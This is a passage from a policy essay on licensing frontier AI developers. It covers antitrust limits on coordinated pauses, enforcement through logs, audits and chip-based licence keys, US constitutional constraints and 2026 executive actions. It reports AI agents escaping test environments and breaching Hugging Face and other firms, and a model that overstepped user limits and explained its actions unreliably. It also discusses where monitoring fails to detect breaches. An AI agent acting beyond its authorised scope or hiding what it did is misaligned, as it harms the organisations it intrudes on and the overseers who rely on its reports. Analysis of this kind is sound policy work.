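An agreement to slow down carries a similar risk. Felstead considers four ways in which developers might pause after somebody discovers a dangerous capability, based on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

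| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer promises a shared auditor that it will pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' case |
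| A law or regulation requires the pause | None from obeying it |

The shared auditor resembles the private certifiers in Ball's framework. If a certifier told all its clients to stop because one had failed a test, it might expose them to a lawsuit, unless the law had given it that power.

A licence condition belongs in the last row. Felstead's reasoning about pauses should also protect a company that stays in the field a statute gives it, but only for what the law requires. It would not protect the holders of the hospital and software licences if they secretly agreed not to apply for each other's field at renewal, because the law did not require that agreement. Companies would probably also be unprotected if an official merely encouraged them to work out a division among themselves.

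Felstead surveys several ways to make cooperation on safety easier. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The Act does not cover agreements to limit output or divide markets. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

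Another precedent is the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would create a similar exemption for sharing information about risks from frontier models. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies, giving them a defence in antitrust cases.

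The antitrust agencies can act without Congress by issuing guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines presumed many collaborations lawful if the companies together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. A collaboration among a few leading AI developers would often fail both tests. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. The department can change its mind later, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

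None of these proposals would let developers divide the market by agreement. A government that wanted separate fields would have to create them by law.

### What the antitrust agencies said in 2026

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel* reported in July that the agencies had still not issued any guidelines.

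The question became urgent in September, when Amodei called for developers to pace their work together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to pass an exemption as part of defence legislation.

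The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion, companies that wanted both regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to the same report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the established companies of trying to shape the rules in their own favour.

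The Justice Department was more welcoming, though it did not promise an exemption. Stanley Woodward, then running its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who had led the two agencies' antitrust work under the previous president, also saw no need for an exemption.

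Mondaq's article distinguishes two kinds of cooperation between developers. Sharing details of an attack or a flaw in a model is much like sharing information about cyber threats, which the US antitrust agencies declared acceptable in 2014. Agreeing on release dates, investment in training or the pace of progress is much closer to an ordinary agreement to limit output.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that Amodei's essay and his rivals' public support for it on the same day amounted to an illegal agreement that would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (complaint, quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

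Public support for an essay seems like weak evidence of a binding agreement, especially since none of the companies had committed to a slower pace. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove a loss. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search. The consumers had offered no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines.

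The plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). A limit on pace that the government wrote into every licence would therefore fall outside their complaint.

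Antitrust specialists outside government mostly shared the agencies' scepticism. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Almost all the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

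If that reading is right, developers can't rely on a good safety argument to defend a private agreement, and the case for putting such limits into law is stronger. A law would also avoid the combination that Ferguson distrusts, because companies that only obey their licences need no exemption. It would not address his concern about barriers to entry.

### Keeping the market open

Among other protections for newcomers and customers, a licensing law could include access duties, which would require a powerful licence holder to deal fairly with other companies. These duties might resemble the remedies in a recent case against Google. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising-technology business, which she had earlier found to be an illegal monopoly. Legal 500 reports that she instead told Google to connect its systems to an open industry standard and let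 publishers export their data. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee the company for six years.

An AI licence could similarly require developers to let customers take their records and custom settings to a competitor. It could also forbid a developer to charge an accounting firm more for its model than it charges its own accounting business. These duties work best alongside identical licences. If each licence covered a different field, a hospital could export its data but would have no other supplier to take it to. Brinkema's order came about 17 months after her ruling against Google, which the company plans to appeal. AI moves too quickly to wait for the courts, so the licence should include these duties from the start.

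Limits on mergers would preserve the number of competitors. In the pricing example, a merger that left two suppliers instead of three would raise the price from $400 to $467. The law would also have to address partial ownership. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and shares in its revenue. A rule like the Bell decree's, which counted only stakes above 50%, would not cover that stake. Jayapal's framework would ban cross-equity stakes and interlocking boards altogether.

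A complete ban on investment by large technology companies might backfire, because new developers often need their money. The regulator could allow investments that carry no votes, board seats or access to confidential plans, and review the rest.

If licences last for a fixed term, the law has to set its length. Jayapal proposes requiring new approval for charters every ten years, which seems far too long for an exclusive right to a field. But very short terms would discourage investment and give officials frequent chances to punish a company they disliked. The regulator could renew a licence's basic permission unless the holder had broken its conditions, but reopen any exclusive field every two or three years.

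Whether licences protect incumbents also depends on who grants them. Under Jayapal's framework, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would deal with smaller ones. Members of Congress don't have to apply a published standard or explain their votes, so an established company with experienced lobbyists would have an advantage over a start-up that had just reached $1 billion.

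An expert authority that published the reasons for its decisions would be harder to capture, because outside researchers could check whether it treated large companies more leniently. It would have to withhold some details, such as how to get past a safeguard, but it could show them to a judge in private.

An independent court or tribunal should then hear appeals. A model the regulator had rejected would normally stay off the market during the appeal. The law would also have to stop established companies from using appeals to delay newcomers. It could let them submit evidence about a rival's safety but not let their court challenges suspend the rival's licence.

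## Can the limits be enforced?

Even a regulator that treated every developer fairly would have to find out whether each one was keeping to its licence. Outsiders can see when a developer publishes a model's weights or puts a new product on sale, but they may never know if the developer lets an unreleased model redesign its own training software.

### What an inspector can see

This table lists the limits from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement, and clear drafting could make some of the harder ones easier.

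| Limit on | What an inspector could check | What the inspector could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing weights | Public download sites | Private or stolen copies |
| Releasing products | The developer's website and price list | Trials with a few chosen customers |
| Total computing power | Chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records | What the computing was for |
| Markets | Contracts and accounts | Resale, and customers who work in several fields |
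| Internal use of a new model | Access records and interviews with staff | Uses that nobody recorded |
| AI research by AI | Records of experiments | How much of the thinking a person did |
| A customer's purpose | Requests and stated plans | Lies, and a harmful project split into innocent-looking parts |

Computing power is fairly easy to measure because a frontier training run needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity. But developers use the same chips to serve customers, so the total is little help in working out what they are training. Limits on using AI to do AI research would probably slow a race more than most other limits, and they are near the bottom of the table.

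Such limits are also hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a programming tool that improves a developer's training software, and whether it would matter if the tool also ran the experiments and picked the best results. Lorica admits being wary of new regulation, but supporters of licensing would have to answer the same questions.

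He thinks it is more practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, but he wonders who would set the criteria. An inspector could check part of this rule from dates alone, by confirming that the evaluation came before the model's first use in research.

### Who would notice a breach?

A log is a record that a computer system makes automatically, for example of which account used which model and when. Logs can show that staff used a model before it had passed its tests, but they rarely show why. The developer also controls the logs, so a regulator might want its own copy of each entry as soon as the system writes it, before anyone can alter it.

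There would be far too many entries for people to read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If each of 20,000 incidents took an official two hours, the work would occupy more than 20 officials for a year.

Inspectors could read a random sample of log entries, but this works only for common breaches. If one entry in 100 showed a breach, an inspector who read 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in 100,000 did, the chance would be about 0.3%.

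Customer checks establish who is buying access to a model. They can keep out a company that has no legitimate reason to test software for flaws, but they can't reveal what an approved customer's employee intends or whether a thief has taken over the account. Smith therefore suggests that licences also require developers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs. That would catch some misuse but reduce customers' privacy.

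Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit resident evaluators, who can examine unreleased models and ask difficult questions on the day a problem occurs. However, managers could hide a project from them, and evaluators who have spent a year among the staff may be reluctant to cause trouble. The regulator could move evaluators between companies and forbid developers to end their access.

An employee who reports wrongdoing may be able to explain a decision that looks harmless in the logs, such as shortening a test because a rival was about to release a product. California's law on frontier developers protects such whistleblowers, and Connecticut's has similar protections, according to Tam's *United States*. But employees can report only what they know, and if AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may understand it.

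Auditors compare a company's records with its promises. Tam reports that Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028. Yearly audits are a good way to check whether a company trains its staff or keeps its incident register properly, but they are poorly suited to checking a model, because the company may have replaced it before the audit.

Governments also rely on developers to report on themselves. From January 2027, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also require regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. These summaries would help the state monitor internal use, one of the least visible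 activities in the table, but the developers write them.

California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the state's law, concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

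A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 suggests why. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases, about a third. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says that the allegations are unproven and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Some cases may have been too minor for the law to require a report.

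Checking developers' claims requires people who understand the technology, and developers want to hire the same people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who proposed the private certifiers discussed earlier, has joined OpenAI.

### Can the chips enforce a limit?

A regulator could also build a limit into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that works only while it holds a valid digital licence. This licence is a cryptographic key, separate from the developer's legal permission to operate.

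Each key sets how much work one particular chip may do, and the body that issues the key signs it with a secret code. The chip checks the signature before it starts work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new key. Each key has a serial number, so the chip can reject one that its owner has already used. The key also identifies the chip, so the owner can't use it on another.

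Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. If each key allows one chip 10²¹ operations, a chip running at full speed will use up its key in about 12 days. In that time the chips together could perform 10²⁶ operations. The developer would need ten rounds of keys, over nearly four months, to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which MacAskill's treaty would require approval. The regulator could stop the run after any round by withholding the next keys.

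But the meter measures how much work a chip does, not what the work is for. It might count ticks of the chip's internal clock, electricity used or data moved to and from memory. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are working on one job, but that job could be training a large model or running a finished one for customers. A hospital's medical research could look much like a forbidden training run of the same size. Chip licences could enforce a cap on computing power, but they would do almost nothing to keep a developer in its field.

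The technology for licensing AI chips isn't ready, though parts of it exist. Intel already sells keys that unlock extra features on some of its processors, and many personal computers check that their start-up software is genuine. But in 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research in this area as nascent. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, whereas here the owner might tamper with the chip. Many existing protections suit small devices such as smart cards, and engineers would have to adapt them to chips that use hundreds of watts and need constant cooling.

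Significant changes to chip design could also take several years to reach production. Meanwhile, manufacturers are selling more and more chips without these features, which makes a future scheme easier to avoid. An update that worked on existing chips would be much more useful, if engineers could make it secure.

False alarms could also repeatedly interrupt training runs. If each of 100,000 chips wrongly shut itself down just once in ten years, the developer would lose an average of about 27 chips a day.

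The keys also create a political danger, because whoever issues them can halt a company by doing nothing. O'Gara and colleagues warn about centralised control and suggest that engineers could design a system in which several parties issue licences jointly. For example, a government might require both the regulator and an independent trustee to approve a refusal.

For a few American developers with known data centres, inspections and checks of electricity bills might work nearly as well as chip licences. Chip licences would be most useful where inspectors can't go or courts can't enforce a judgment.

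### Breaches that nobody intended

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that a developer may not always control whether it obeys its licence, contrary to the assumption made so far in this section.

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) left the test environment for one of OpenAI's security evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face dates the activity to 9–13 July and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, connected it to the break-in, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

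At the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). In August, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) described further unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering someone else's systems (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

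These incidents show that a company can break into another company's computers without anyone deciding to. They mostly happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack, and OpenAI has said that the main model in the July case was running with reduced safeguards, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the model's planned October release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

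Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't give up, so developers have a commercial reason to accept some risk of overstepping. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. An inspector could easily confirm that the model was not on sale, but would need access to the company to find out how the model was being used internally.

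If a licence had forbidden OpenAI to let a test model reach outside networks, the company would have been in breach for about ten days before it knew. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovering a breach would not have started until 19 July, after the attack had ended.

Legislators would have to decide how the law treats such a breach. If the law punished only deliberate breaches, a developer would gain by not examining its own systems closely. If it punished all breaches equally, a developer that found one might hide it. A reasonable compromise would be to hold the developer responsible for whatever its systems do, reduce the penalty if it reports the breach promptly, and punish concealment much more severely.

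The developer should probably also be responsible for its contractors' actions. ITPro has linked incidents at several developers to misconfigurations by an outside testing firm. If responsibility passed to the contractor, a developer could reduce its legal risk by outsourcing its most dangerous tests.

A licence could also require systems that stop a run automatically. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. An automatic stop would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that seems a minor drawback for any run in which a capable model can use tools.

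Agents could also take a developer outside its licensed field. If a hospital asked an agent to fix its appointment system, the agent might sign up for a software supplier's service and start changing that supplier's code. The developer would then be working for a software firm that its licence did not allow it to serve, though neither the developer nor the hospital had asked for this.

### Fines and suspensions

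A fine discourages a deliberate breach only if it costs more, on average, than the developer expects to gain. In the earlier example of three developers with identical licences, a six-month lead brought developer A an extra $12 billion. If A could get that lead by breaking a rule and had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $48 billion, which is more than two years of A's normal income.

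Existing penalties are tiny by comparison. The Paypers reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger amount is 0.025% of A's gain. In the California lawsuit, the state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but it might count them differently. The state is also seeking an order that would change how OpenAI works, which could matter far more than the fines.

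Fines set as a share of a developer's income would be harder to ignore, but the developer would still have the model it had trained illegally. The regulator could therefore forbid the developer to sell that model or use it in research. That would take away much of the gain, though the developer's researchers would keep what they had learned.

Suspending the licence would be a stronger threat, because the developer would lose income and time while its rivals caught up. But a government might be unwilling to carry it out. The US government already has full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. If the country's armed forces or power companies came to depend on one developer's models, officials might prefer almost anything to shutting that developer down. The developer's managers would know this, so the threat would deter them much less.

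Having several licence holders makes the limits easier to enforce, provided that they can replace each other. If three developers all serve hospitals, the regulator can suspend one and the hospitals can move to the others, as long as those have enough spare computing power. If each developer has its own field, suspending the one that serves hospitals leaves every hospital without a supplier. Separate fields would make each licence holder too important to punish, which is a serious weakness of that arrangement.

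The regulator could avoid the problem by suspending only part of a licence. It might stop a developer from training new models or taking on new customers but let it keep serving existing customers with older models. OpenAI imposed similar limits on itself after the September incident. According to Digital Trends, it stopped the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable systems.

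Parliament or Congress could also set some penalties in advance. For example, a developer that concealed a model's escape might automatically lose its right to train new models for three months. This would make it harder for officials to protect a company they favoured or invent a punishment for one they disliked. Bills in Congress include ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

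### What American law would allow

A developer that lost its licence would probably go to court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, thought a law requiring approval before training or releasing a model could survive in American courts if Congress wrote it carefully.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the most obvious ground for a challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the government required an export licence. A district court agreed with him that his software was a form of speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

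Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, but not its weights. It probably also protects text that a person uses a model to write, though a model would have no speech rights of its own.

A rule that bars people from speaking until an official permits it is a prior restraint, and courts are usually suspicious of such rules. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a requirement for approval before a model's release as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend. Requiring AI research to be kept secret would be a classic prior restraint, which a court would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

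A licence could probably forbid a developer to publish its model's weights, but a ban on publishing a paper about how it trained the model would be much harder to defend. Limits on the political opinions a chatbot may express would also be very hard to defend.

The regulator's authority could be challenged too. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that existing laws would not be enough and that Congress would have to pass a new one. A law that mentioned only safety might not let the regulator assign hospitals and software firms to different developers, so Congress would have to authorise that explicitly.

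They are less worried about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. They advise Congress to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This would be particularly important for exclusive fields, because a company that had spent billions on serving hospitals would argue that the field belonged to it. The law should make clear that the right ends with the licence. In an emergency, the regulator could suspend a developer first and hold a hearing within days.

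Mark and Scher see slow procedure as the largest obstacle to an approval scheme. An agency usually has to propose a rule, collect comments, answer them and then defend the result in court. By then, developers might have replaced the models that prompted the rule. Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in an AI regulator. But many of the procedures that slow an agency down exist to protect companies from unfair decisions.

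### Is licensing feasible at all?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough criticism of AI licensing on practical grounds. It argues that proposals often fail to match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that technical and institutional problems may make it nearly impossible for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models.

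Safety tests work best when they resemble real use. A crash test, for example, copies the way cars collide on the road. But nobody knows every use of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it, so it is hard to say what a safety test should copy.

Narrow licences partly answer this objection. If a developer applies to serve only hospitals, the regulator can test how the model handles patients' records and doctors' questions. The objection still applies to dangers inside the company, such as sabotage or escape, which don't depend on who the customers are.

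Guha and colleagues also ask which updates should require a new licence, and describe the FDA's approach to medical devices that use AI. The FDA had approved 950 of these devices by August 2024. A manufacturer can make limited updates without applying again if they follow a plan agreed in advance, but the plan does not cover a change of setting or patient group. An AI regulator could copy this by approving a list of routine changes with each model. But most of these devices do one narrow job, and it is much harder to predict how an update will affect a model that does thousands of jobs.

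Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could find enough experts, or that the number of models needing a licence would stay small as training gets cheaper. A regulator might also work faster by being less careful, and they cite research suggesting that the FDA has sped up its drug reviews partly by relying on less evidence.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article, estimates that a dedicated agency and clear standards would also take months, if not years, to set up. The article recommends starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under an official's supervision. A trial with one developer and one field would be a sensible way to test whether inspectors can keep up.

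Only part of their argument about the mismatch between rules and harms still holds. As an illustration, they compared what ChatGPT and Wikipedia offered someone asking about pandemics, and found the general pointers substantially similar. They suggested that control over laboratories and suppliers might reduce the danger more. That remains a good reason to regulate laboratories. But the comparison used a much weaker model than those of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what today's models add.

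The objection no longer holds in cybersecurity, where *Trust but Verify* describes once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented. In the Hugging Face case, the AI systems themselves caused the harm, so a rule about testing such systems would have addressed its source.

Most of the other objections are reasons to keep a licensing scheme small. A regulator with 50 experts might manage to supervise five companies, but not every business that adapts a model.

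### Developers without a licence

Even a perfectly enforced licence restricts only the developers who hold one. Guha and colleagues expected evasion from abroad to be especially hard to prevent, and they compare the problem with export controls. Governments had so much trouble tracking software across borders that they turned to controlling hardware, and some companies then altered their products to avoid the rules.

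The United States could ban unlicensed foreign models from its market. Large companies would probably obey, since they have contracts and reputations to protect. A ban would be much less effective against models with published weights, because there may be no supplier to punish.

The benefit of restricting licensed models depends on how far unlicensed models lag behind them. If a licensed model gains a dangerous ability and a freely available one matches it nine months later, restricting the licensed model gives people at most nine months to prepare. The regulator should measure the lag separately for each dangerous ability, because a model that is far behind in mathematics might be close in hacking.

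A limit on pace would shorten unlicensed developers' lag behind licence holders. Suppose the unlicensed developers are nine months behind and progress at the frontier's usual speed. If a common rule halves the speed of every licence holder, the unlicensed developers will catch up in 18 months. They might take longer, because some learn from the leaders' published research or train on the leaders' products, and would slow down too. But a regulator that ignored unlicensed developers could end up holding back only the developers it could inspect.

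Hardware gives governments some influence abroad. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers could narrow down the location.

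This would make it harder to smuggle chips to a developer that refuses inspection. It would not affect chips already in use without the feature, or those from a manufacturer outside the scheme. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several smaller data centres, which could make large runs harder to spot.

Reliable checks on chips might eventually help rival governments agree on a common limit, since each could confirm that the other was keeping to it. Without such an agreement, a regulator has to be careful about which limits it imposes alone, because some restrictions on sales would push customers towards models it can't control. In the earlier pricing example, giving each developer its own field raised the yearly price from $400 to $600, and a hospital might well respond by downloading an unlicensed model instead.

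## How close have governments come?

No Western government has yet passed a law requiring frontier developers to hold a licence. The United States came closest in the summer of 2026. Officials influenced who could use two companies' newest models and when, although Congress had never required developers to get permission. China already requires companies to register many generative AI services before releasing them to the public, mainly to control the services' content.

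Four tests help to tell a licensing scheme from other kinds of control:

- Does a developer need permission before it trains or releases a model?
- Can several developers get that permission on terms that anyone can read?
- Does the permission limit what a developer may do with the model?
- Can a developer appeal to someone independent if officials refuse?

### An order that ruled out licensing

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) dates Executive Order 14409 to 2 June 2026, though the government did not publish it until 5 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

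The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The three agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who may use the model early, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026).

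An earlier draft of the executive order asked for up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the industry argued this would slow releases. The objection was reasonable, because 90 days is roughly the gap between Anthropic's June and September models.

All of this was voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still described the order as a significant change, because the administration had not previously dealt directly with evaluating frontier models before release.

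### Two restricted releases

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Reddy explains that the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. The company could not reliably do this, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

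Formally, the government had only limited who could be a customer, as a licence might. The limit became a total ban because Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it. A regulator putting a similar limit in a licence would need to give developers time to build the necessary checks.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release the model broadly. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress.

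In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order required, but declined to publish it, so developers outside the discussions couldn't read the terms on which the government expected them to cooperate. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

### Was this de facto licensing?

De facto licensing is government control over releases that works like a licence, without a law that creates one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built such a system through a combination of steps, none of which was enough on its own. In its view, officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it.

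Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice. A developer can't test its own model against a classified benchmark, so it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The government also helps choose the early users, which makes taking part commercially valuable. And a developer might cooperate now to avoid tougher rules later, a motive Reddy takes from a Council on Foreign Relations assessment.

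The main reason not to call the framework licensing is that a licence requirement makes an activity unlawful without permission, and the executive order did not. OpenAI agreed to a request, which a developer that thought the government was bluffing could have refused. If enough developers refused, the framework would become irrelevant, though Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

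It is unclear what developers should have learned from Anthropic's experience. The company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June restrictions might have been part of that dispute, or a response to a model that was unusually good at hacking. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If so, the restrictions were not a punishment for refusing to cooperate, and a developer with a less dangerous model would have had less to fear.

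The evidence also covers only two companies over about a month. OpenAI itself decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, the best-known cancelled release since then. The administration has since relied more on companies checking themselves.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the period from 12 June to 8 July, when one company had withdrawn its best models because of a government order and another was waiting for approval to sell its own. Whether the term also fits the system since August depends largely on a framework that the public can't read. It does if the framework makes early access to customers conditional on government approval, but not if the framework only offers free testing.

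The June restrictions would have made a poor licensing scheme anyway, because they gave the government control over releases and customers without published standards or a clear way to appeal. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. He could also hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. The center's article gives no evidence that either has happened, but a published standard and a right of appeal would make both harder.

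Reddy mentions proposals for the government to take ownership stakes in AI developers. Such stakes would create a further conflict of interest, because a government that owned part of one developer would gain financially from delaying that developer's competitors.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls and have an independent outside auditor check them. A committee of each company's board would then examine the auditor's reports.

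Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Still, the accord's text left open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time.

A moral obligation is difficult to enforce, and the accord at first had no timetable that would show whether a company was keeping to it. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

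| By | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will introduce internal controls, including checks for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

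Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the minimum standards are any good, because the companies will help write them. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That involves the people who understand the technology best, but also the companies that gain from easy standards, or from standards that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A new developer has no obvious way to influence the standards.

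Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the government's approach to AI, CBS News reported in early October (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

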